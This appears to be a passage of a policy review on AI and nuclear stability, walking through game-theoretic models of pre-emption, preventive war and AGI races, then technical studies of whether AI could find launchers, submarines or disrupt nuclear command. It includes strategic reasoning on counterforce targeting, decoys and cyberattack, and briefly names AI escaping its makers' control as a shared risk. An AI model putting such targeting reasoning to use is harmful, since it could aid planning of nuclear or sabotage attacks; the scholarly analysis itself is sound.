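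Small changes in these numbers make a large difference. If the most nervous kind had a threshold of 0.12 instead of 0.08, the danger would stay at 10%. If the calmest kind had a threshold of 0.4, both sides would be certain to attack. A modest improvement in AI surveillance might therefore leave crisis stability unchanged or destroy it, depending on facts about the other side that no government can observe.

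James Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear is a more likely route to nuclear war than a planned first strike. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he guesses that in normal times few leaders would think a first strike worth the risks, even if AI improved its chances of success.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

Preventive war is harder to explain, because there is time to negotiate. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that war is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning a war over a disputed province, and the war would cost each side a tenth of the province's value. The state should accept anything over 60% of the province, and its rival should be willing to give up anything under 80%. Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still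 fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) developed the second explanation, arguing that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides are fully informed. In a two-period version of the argument, two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p1* and a war later with the lower probability *p2*. Fighting reduces its payoff by *c*, and it gives the second period weight *d*. The winner of a war keeps the prize from then on.

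Fighting now is worth *p1*(1 + *d*) − *c* to the declining state. To avoid war, the rising state can hand over the entire prize in the first period, which is worth 1, but it cannot offer more than that. By the second period it will be strong, and it will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then. That is *p2* − *c*, or nothing if the war would cost more than it was worth. The declining state therefore attacks if

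*p1*(1 + *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* · max(0, *p2* − *c*).

If *p1* = 0.7, *p2* = 0.2, *d* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, fighting is worth 1.3 and waiting 1.1, so the state attacks even though its rival has offered everything it can today. If *c* is 1.5 instead, fighting is worth −0.1 and waiting 1, so the state does not attack.

The size of the shift matters as much as the cost. With *c* at 0.1, the declining state attacks only if its later chance of winning will be below 0.4. If it expects to slip from 0.7 to 0.6, the rising state can compensate it and both avoid war. A large AI lead is therefore more dangerous if it arrives suddenly than if it builds up over many rounds of bargaining.

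Powell found the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks and disputes over sources of power. AI chips seem to be such a source. A state that gives up computing power to buy peace this year will have less to bargain with next year, so the concession may only lead to further demands.

Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, lists the costs of peace as a separate reason for rational states to fight. In the example, if *c* is 0.5, fighting is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 1, so the state waits. But if keeping up with its rival costs the state 0.1 in each period, waiting is worth only 0.8, and it attacks.

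### What an AI lead would have to change

Nuclear weapons discourage preventive war by making *c*, the cost of war, enormous. Once *c* is larger than *p2*, the condition for attack reduces to *c* < *p1*(1 + *d*) − 1. Even a state certain to win would then hold back if *c* exceeded *d*, the value it places on having the whole prize in the second period. The damage from a nuclear exchange would far exceed the value of almost anything two countries might dispute.

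Fearon's RAND chapter explains why a general improvement in military power would not change this. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and skill decide the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war and a weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome. An AI lead that produced faster growth or better drones would therefore help in a conventional war but not much in a nuclear crisis. Fearon thinks the leading state would need either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence to undo nuclear deterrence.

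The declining state could regain its incentive to attack if the expected loss were small enough, for example if it sabotaged data centres instead of invading. In the example, it attacks if the expected loss is below 0.4. Suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 30. If sabotage has a 5% chance of starting one, the expected loss is 1.5 and the state holds back. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 0.3 and it attacks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a declining state might well reason this way and expect to keep a cyber or conventional attack limited. But *p1* now has to mean the chance that sabotage permanently removes the rival's lead, and 0.7 looks high for that when the rival can rebuild.

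The incentive could also return if the declining state feared something worse than losing the prize, such as a rival with superintelligence disarming and overthrowing it. Suppose the state suffers this extra loss, *L*, in the second period whether it loses a war now or gives way later. With *c* at 1.5, the state attacks whenever *L* is more than about 1.6. If *L* is 2, for example, fighting now is worth −0.7 and waiting is worth −1. If war costs 10, *L* has to be more than about 14.

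Domination therefore has to be worse than the war that would prevent it. That is hard to believe if the war would destroy the country, though leaders who care most about keeping power may see it differently. The attacker must also hold two beliefs that are in tension: that its own nuclear weapons will soon fail to deter its rival, and that its rival's nuclear weapons do not make an attack suicidal today. Although Rendall and colleagues have doubts about such a war, they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

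*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the commitment problem to a possible American lead. It identifies two reasons other countries might doubt an American promise not to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their survival. A penalty that would keep the United States to its word today, such as a loss of reputation or a large sum of money, might look trivial once it had overwhelming power. American intentions might also change, either because new people took office or because the same people became more ambitious as dominance came within reach.

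Uncertainty makes the promise easier to believe. A rival may doubt that AI can give any state such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it for trampling. If the rival gives even odds at each step, the chance of being trampled is one in eight. The *L* of 2 in the example then becomes an expected loss of 0.25, far too little to justify a war costing 1.5. Patell and Guest conclude that modest reassurance might keep a rival from attacking. This complicates Kreps's view that ambiguity is the main danger. Uncertainty about what AI will deliver weakens the case for a preventive war, even though uncertainty about how nervous the enemy is can feed a pre-emptive spiral in a crisis.

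### Two countries and a race to AGI

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when a race to AGI between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. Their model covers only the decision to hurry and leaves out the option of attacking. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

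In their model, each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. One country is certain to develop AGI. That country receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which now stands for the harm from disasters such as misuse or loss of control, not from a preventive war.

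Accelerating against a slow rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is smaller than *c*, the game is a coordination game in which it is stable for both countries to hold back or for both to accelerate, and both prefer the outcome in which they both hold back.

To see the difference, let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating is 2.

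| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | Payoffs if *c* = 3 (coordination game) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for the faster country, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster country, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

In both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. This is true however large *c* becomes, because the rival's acceleration has already exposed both countries to the disaster. Greater danger makes mutual restraint possible, but it does not stop a race in which each country expects the other to accelerate. To stop racing, each would need good evidence that the other was holding back.

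*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model of an AGI race, in which waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect a state's decision to deploy. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting preserves the peace. There, a state gains from a first strike only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage if that fails, and *I* is the loss incurred by acting at all. With *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and π = 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 102. Doubling *D* raises that to 202, while raising π to 0.9 lowers it to about 12.

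The bleak result about AGI comes from assuming that one state's restraint makes no difference to the outcome. Abraham and colleagues assume that no disaster occurs if both states hold back, so in their model the size of the disaster does affect what states do. The two papers therefore differ on the empirical question of whether a race has so many participants, or such determined ones, that none of them can lower the risk by slowing down.

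AGI will probably take more than one decision to build, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round. In this version *p* is the chance that a round passes without AGI. Until it arrives, each country earns *C* per round if both keep to the baseline, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

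((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the second bracket equals 1. If *p* is 0.9, restraint is stable as long as the baseline pace earns at least 0.12 more per round than accelerating alone. If *p* is 0.5, the margin must exceed 1. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. Restraint also requires careful development to yield more in the meantime than getting ahead of a careful rival, which is doubtful in a market that rewards whoever releases a product first.

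Threats can relax that requirement. Suppose both countries agree to hold back, and both will accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. When AGI is still far off, this can work as long as each country does better per round when both hold back than when both race. The agreement fails if neither country can detect that the other has accelerated.

### Sabotage and trust

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and sudden "wonder weapons" produced by an AGI breakthrough, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes shared risks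 that accumulate, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

Mutual sabotage is an equilibrium only if the expected penalty for sabotage is small. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 to each country. A country that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim gets 0, and if both sabotage, each gets 1. Each country then gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does. If sabotage also carried an expected penalty of more than 1, for instance because a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate, neither country would do it. Repeated play can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but it intensifies competition in Root's model.

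Katzke and Futerman model the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. As in Rousseau's stag hunt, each side does best if both cooperate, in this case through mutual restraint. They rank winning alone lower because the attempt might provoke a frightened rival to attack, and the winner might lose control of its own system. Even if it kept control, whoever ran the system might gain so much power at home that a democracy would not survive.

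Katzke and Futerman address people who want the United States to race, and who assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed and mainly seek security. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts both should also expect the race to be disastrous, since an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the state that lost control of it.

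The RAND model treats the size of the disaster as independent of the size of the prize, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If the disaster instead grows with the prize, *c* might always be 30% of *A* − *B*. With *x* at 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 25% of *A* − *B*, which is less than *c*. The result is a coordination game however valuable AGI is, so arguing that the prize is larger no longer strengthens the case for racing.

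A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, but only if states can check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. Vaynman and Volpe think almost the opposite about AI in general. Whether states could check on each other therefore depends on whether the decisive work happens in a few special projects or grows out of ordinary commercial development. Commercial development seems more likely, since private companies now lead the field.

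### Who cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state will use a powerful technology before it understands how to use it safely. Two states learn about the technology over time, and in each period they decide whether to deploy it and in what form. A more powerful version raises a state's chance of winning but also the chance of a disaster that harms both. Each state's payoff is −1 for a disaster, 0 for victory and −*e* for defeat. The parameter *e*, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, or how bad a rival's victory would be for the state.

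In a simplified version, a state is behind and will lose unless it deploys now. Deploying gives it a probability *w* of winning and δ of causing a disaster; otherwise it still loses. It will take the gamble if its enmity toward its rival, *e*, is greater than δ/(*w* + δ). If δ is 0.1 and *w* is 0.4, an enmity above 0.2 is enough. If *w* is only 0.05, enmity has to be above 0.67. In this model, the danger comes from a state that is behind and hostile but still has a real chance of winning.

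In the full model, such a state becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then perform as well as before with less risk. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to win by gambling, the opposite happens and a closer race is more dangerous. The model gives some formal support to Horowitz's idea that insecure states take more risks with AI, although here the insecurity comes from trailing in a race rather than from a vulnerable deterrent.

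Making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they can both hold off until one of them has mastered the technology. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead them to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. The overall chance of disaster would rise, and only further improvements would bring it down again. Better-tested AI for nuclear warning could have a similar effect if the improvement made states willing to adopt it before it was reliable enough to trust.

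### What happens when rivals learn more about each other

Kreps's case for faster progress relies on openness, which is often a remedy for mistrust. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that openness can help or hurt. In their model, two states with different research capabilities each decide how much performance to give up for safety. They compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which each also knows its rival's.

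Learning about a rival has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would not change who wins, but if they discover they are close, both cut corners drastically. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. Openness makes the race safer when luck plays a large part, but it can make the race more dangerous when the smallest lead decides the winner and the rivals are hostile.

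In the extreme case, where the state with the better performance always wins, the leader's level of safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.45 reduces the chance to 50%, and a gap of 0.9 reduces it to zero.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build its own. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model only if each side's capabilities are treated as private. When both sides know of a wide gap, the model predicts that the state behind will compete less.

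The model also leaves out an important choice for nuclear-armed rivals, which is whether to attack before the other's technology shifts the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but set it aside to study accidents. A state that learns it is hopelessly behind gives up in their model, but might attack for that reason in Fearon and Powell's. Publishing evidence of a large American lead could therefore make China less likely to cut corners on safety but more likely to consider sabotage.

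### Which results depend on the chosen payoffs

Nobody has measured the value of reaching AGI first, the harm from a shared disaster, or the loss from being dominated. The models reach different conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about these quantities.

| Model | Assumption that matters most | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling's pre-emption | Striking first reduces the damage a state suffers | Forces on both sides that survive any first strike |
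| Fearon and Powell's preventive war | The rising state cannot bind itself | A slower shift in power, or a war that costs more than it could gain |
| Abraham and colleagues | Haste by either country endangers both | A shared cost larger or smaller than the gain from accelerating |
| Root | Each country gains by sabotaging the other | Shared risks large enough to reward cooperation |
| Katzke and Futerman | Winning the race is itself disastrous | A state that expects to win without war and keep control |
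| Stafford and colleagues | Defeat is bad, but a disaster is worse | Lower enmity, or a weaker state behind |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety reduces performance in the race | A change in how decisive a small lead is |

Whether a race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on the payoffs. In the RAND example, changing one invented number from 1 to 3 removed the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs depend on what leaders believe, so a government that is optimistic about controlling AI could see a prisoner's dilemma where a more worried one sees a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one assessment of the risks, so they do not examine what happens when a worried state faces an optimistic one. With the payoffs in the table, a country that thinks *c* is 1 accelerates whatever its rival does. A rival that thinks *c* is 3 will also accelerate if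 it knows this, although it would have preferred to hold back.

The models' results about the direction of effects are more robust than their numerical results. Making a first strike less damaging to the attacker lowers the fear needed to trigger one, whatever the exact figures. A preventive attack becomes more tempting when the shift in power is larger and faster, or when war would be less destructive. Greater enmity never makes the race safer in the model by Stafford and colleagues, and it reduces safety in the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

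The danger of war also affects the race. Abraham and colleagues include conflict between great powers in their shared cost *c*. If accelerating might provoke a nuclear-armed rival to attack, *c* rises, and a prisoner's dilemma could become a coordination game in which both countries would prefer to hold back. But each would still have to trust the other to do so, which is hard if the other is preparing to attack its data centres.

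## Technical studies of whether AI can threaten nuclear forces

In the formal models, a government's temptation to strike first depends on how much of the enemy's arsenal the strike would destroy. Engineers and military analysts have tried to estimate this, mostly from public information, because armed forces keep the best data secret. Most expect AI to make hidden weapons easier to find, but think enough weapons would still survive for retaliation. Those who disagree argue mainly about cost, which AI might change quickly.

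### How the modern debate began

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press started the current debate in 2017 with an article in the journal *International Security*, which they summarised in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States protect nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, moving and hiding them, and owning many of them. Lieber and Press argued that all three protections were weakening.

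In 1985, by their estimate, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a reinforced silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90%. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that greater accuracy also made it more useful to aim several warheads at one silo. Attackers used to gain little from this because the first explosion, even if it missed the silo, could destroy or deflect the warheads behind it. Accurate warheads either hit or fail in flight, so a second can make up for the failure of the first. If their failures are unrelated, two warheads that each have a 90% chance of destroying a silo have a 99% chance together.

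AI makes little difference to silos, because their positions are known, but it matters more for hidden weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press thought that better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing had since made the task much easier. Their evidence on hidden weapons is thinner, however. Ludvik points out that their analysis of how well sensors could cover a road network dealt with North Korea, and that they conceded in a footnote that it did not apply to countries as large as Russia and China. Their evidence on submarines came from the Cold War.

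A first strike also has to succeed in several places within minutes. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make one feasible, but that the attacker would have to keep the enemy from launching on warning, find and sink its missile submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, hit its silos, and shoot down any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders would also have to be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

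### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said AI is well suited to finding these launchers because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Developers could train recognition software on photographs of the launchers, some of which China parades through Beijing. An attacker would then fire nuclear weapons at the area where each launcher might be, so narrowing that area would reduce the number of warheads needed.

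Horowitz stresses that after finding a launcher, the attacker must send its position to a weapon, which must then reach the target, and by then the launcher will have moved. Suppose, with invented figures, that a launcher drives at 40 km/h and a warhead arrives half an hour after a satellite spots the launcher. The launcher could be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 km, the attacker needs at least 25 warheads, or fewer if the launcher has to stay on a few roads. If the delay is six minutes, one warhead is enough. AI can speed up recognition and communication, but the missile's flight still takes time. Constant tracking and almost instant strikes would solve the problem, though Horowitz doubts that anyone should count on them.

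Some countermeasures are cheap. In the example, a launcher that drives twice as fast raises the number of warheads needed to destroy it from 25 to 100. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also mentioned netting over roads, decoy vehicles, and short moves at night or under cloud. Darkness and cloud would give less protection against the dense network of radar satellites that Pimpale expects. In a crisis the defender could attack the satellites, but that would be provocative. Lieber told Inside Science that North Korea would find an answer to whatever the United States developed.

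A state can also respond to better tracking by building more launchers. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) warns that this response leads to arms races.

### How many launchers would survive

Even very good tracking may not be enough. Suppose the attacker has the same, independent probability of finding and destroying each launcher.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
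|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

If an attacker has a 0.90 probability of destroying each launcher, it has almost no chance of destroying all 100. At 0.99 that chance rises to 37%, which still leaves a 63% chance that at least one missile capable of destroying a city survives. The last column shows why small arsenals are in more danger and why Lieber and Press thought further cuts in nuclear weapons could be destabilising.

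In practice, one problem often causes many failures at once, so assuming that failures are independent can be badly misleading. Suppose the tracking system has a 90% chance of working perfectly and a 10% chance of being jammed by the enemy and finding nothing. Ten launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is now 90%.

A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose the system has a 95% chance of working as designed and destroying each launcher with probability 0.99. The other 5% of the time, the enemy has found a way to fool it, and that probability drops to 0.2. About five launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 35%. If the failures were independent, the chance would be only 0.6% for the same average. Shared failures can therefore make complete success much more likely than independent failures would. They also make the bad outcome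 much worse, because about 80 launchers survive one time in twenty.

Decoys can cause this kind of shared failure. Suppose the defender adds 300 convincing decoys to its 100 launchers, and the attacker has enough weapons for 200 targets. About half the real launchers escape attack, so about 50 survive even if each weapon works 99% of the time. Software that could recognise the decoys would bring the number of surviving launchers back down to one. A better decoy would raise it again and protect the whole force at once.

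Leaders also differ in how much risk they will accept. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough.

### Finding missile submarines

A state hunting missile submarines must detect a faint signal, determine that it comes from a submarine, locate the submarine and track it. It must also be ready to sink all the submarines at once. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could deny the attacker a meaningful victory.

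Seawater blocks radar, so navies find submarines mainly by sound. Submarines have become so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that better signal processing cannot fully make up for this quietness, because a detector sensitive enough to catch faint signals also raises more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose there are ten submarines in an area divided into a million patches of sea. A detector that finds 99% of submarines and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of empty patches would report about ten real submarines and 1,000 false ones. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, 100 would remain, and the enemy could add more by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

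*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies that feature most in this debate and finds that only one, the use of AI to process passive sonar (listening for a submarine's own noise), can improve detection. Sanchez calls this advance evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Pimpale is more hopeful that satellites could find submarines. Radar can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and he reports that certain laser sensors can find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But he accepts that satellites would reveal positions only briefly and that underwater drones would then have to track the submarines. Horowitz doubts that drones could do this, because small ones have little power and communication underwater is difficult. He thinks that tracking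 even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

According to Stefanick, American missile submarines are extremely hard to detect and can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Chinese and Russian ones are easier to detect, so they stay near home in protected areas known as bastions, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can threaten anything that hunts them. The main hunters are American attack submarines, whose number in the Atlantic and Pacific fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain near home than near an enemy. Stefanick therefore expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them over the next 20 years.

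By the same reasoning, China's planned undersea surveillance network is less of a threat to American missile submarines than it sounds. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. The network could make those waters dangerous for American attack submarines, and so help protect China's own missile submarines. It would reveal much less about an American missile submarine far out in the open ocean.

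Still, submarines have been vulnerable before. Lieber and Press write that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Winter-Levy thinks even this advantage never made a disarming strike possible. The episode does show that a navy can fall behind for years before it adapts.

### Improving missile defence

If a first strike has already destroyed most of an enemy's missiles, a missile defense system has to stop only those that remain. It must still detect the launches, track warheads flying at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them, all in less than half an hour.

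Suppose ten missiles survive a first strike and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target. If the defender fires four interceptors at each missile, 40 in all, it has a 94% chance of stopping any one missile but only a 52% chance of stopping all ten. If each missile also releases four convincing decoys, the defender needs 200 interceptors for the same odds.

AI might help missile defenses predict flight paths and tell warheads from decoys. But the software would need reliable data on the enemy's decoys, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the enemy could hide those data or corrupt them by altering its missile tests. He also said that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's could cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

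Many newer proposals, including the American Golden Dome programme, would put interceptors in orbit. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate that such a system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending heavily on how long the enemy missile's engine burns. They estimate the initial cost at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the owner would have to keep replacing interceptors as they fell out of orbit. Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

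An enemy could also evade missile defenses. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, and small nuclear devices smuggled into the country. He suggests that if drug smugglers can get past border controls, a nuclear-armed state could too.

### Disrupting command and communications

An attacker might try to block the order to fire rather than destroy every weapon. The American nuclear command system combines satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems, while the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* puts the number above 250.

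Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten this system, and the hardest to judge. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, but could use software flaws found by AI to confuse operators or delay their response. Even a short delay might help the attacker, because a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory can cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. Hays and Miniero (2024), in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, warn that digital upgrades to American satellites will improve their capabilities but open more routes for cyberattack.

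States can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks and keep several independent ways to send orders. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Fearon adds that a cyberattack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation.

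Preparing a cyberattack can itself start a crisis. The attacker probably needs continuing access to the enemy's network, and an enemy that discovers the intrusion may take it for the beginning of a first strike.

### Would AGI or a large lead change the answer?

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would end mutual vulnerability. He objects to debates that assume AGI can do anything physics allows, because no policy could protect anyone from that, and he looks instead for limits on what AGI could do. He argues that it could not predict which plan of attack a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. It also could not predict whether two countries will be at war in three years, because that depends on too many hidden interactions.

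Fearon applies the same reasoning to a first strike, in which thousands of machines and people would have to perform correctly on the first attempt. He does not see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when nobody can rehearse the operation in the real world. He also cites Edward Geist, who believes that combining the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks AI may work as a "fog of war machine" that helps the side trying to deceive.

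The defender could also change where it keeps its weapons. Fearon notes that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarines could not follow. His other suggestions include hiding nuclear weapons inside an adversary's country. Such responses would preserve deterrence, but he accepts that they could be dangerous in themselves.

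Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike has been impractical so far but attributes this to the expense. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A state with a large lead could then afford satellite networks, underwater drones and interceptors together, while its rival still paid the old prices. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. He thinks this might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo against such a strike.

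His figures do not fully support this. In his example, an enemy missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the state with the shield loses any spending contest. He then supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000, but he forecasts only a tenfold drop. That would make the two prices equal, and a shield usually needs more than one interceptor for each missile.

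He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration make up between about half and 70% of their spending, so removing both entirely would make their products only two or three times cheaper. The rest of the tenfold drop would have to come from cheaper parts and production. As one reason to expect this, Pimpale notes that a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

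The leading state would also have to keep its lead while it developed the ability to disarm its rival. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that this would take two to five years for a state with a sufficient lead in AI. During that time the rival could buy decoys, cover roads and build launchers, none of which requires advanced AI. Pimpale argues that the leading state could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. Lalwani concedes that very rapid AI progress could change her conclusion. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether factories and armed forces could put new designs to use as quickly as AI produced them.

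Fearon makes the stronger case, that no state could be confident of destroying all of a rival's weapons. His argument does less to rule out a partial strike. Better tracking could make such a strike more tempting in a crisis, as in the models of pre-emption. He recognises this danger and advises states to make their retaliatory forces more robust.

### What testing could settle

Experiments could help resolve some of these disputes. A navy can hunt its own submarines, and an intelligence agency can track a rival's launchers in peacetime and check later whether it was right. Such trials could measure how far away sonar can detect a quiet submarine, or how often software mistakes an ordinary truck for a launcher.

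Tests cannot establish that a whole first strike would work. To be 95% confident of destroying a launcher at least 99% of the time, an attacker would need about 300 successful trials without a single failure. The trials would also have to resemble a real war, and an enemy can hold back its best decoys until war begins. Cyberweapons are even harder to test. Trying one on the real network could look like an attack, so the attacker has to practise on a copy built from incomplete knowledge. Even a state's knowledge of its own system is limited. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current model or simulation can capture the full complexity of nuclear command in a real crisis.

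The defender knows less than the attacker because it cannot see the results of the attacker's tests. Suppose a government with 100 launchers thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival could destroy each one with probability 0.90, and a 20% chance that the true figure is 0.99. It then faces about a 7% risk of losing every launcher in a first strike, and almost all of that risk comes from the 0.99 case, which it considers unlikely. More launchers or a higher state of alert may therefore seem a sensible precaution, even to a government that finds the optimistic studies more convincing.

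The Modern War Institute expects leads in the contest between hiding and finding to be brief and hard to recognise at the time. That uncertainty could restrain the leading state, but it could also drive the defender to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

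## Analyses of preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

A government that sees a rival's AI programme as a threat to its nuclear deterrent can attack the programme years before it produces a weapon, rather than strengthen its own nuclear forces. Possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller uses "preventive attack" for all such acts, from missile strikes to quiet sabotage. Analysts who seem to disagree about the likelihood of an attack often have different acts in mind.

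### When leaders would be tempted

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how AGI, defined in roughly the usual way, would affect international politics if it were coming, without asking whether it is. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

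| Variable | Attack is more tempting if leaders expect | Attack is less tempting if leaders expect |
|---|---|---|
| The shift in the balance of power | Explosive growth and decisive military advantages that arrive fast and last | Slow spread through the economy and armed forces, with time to catch up |
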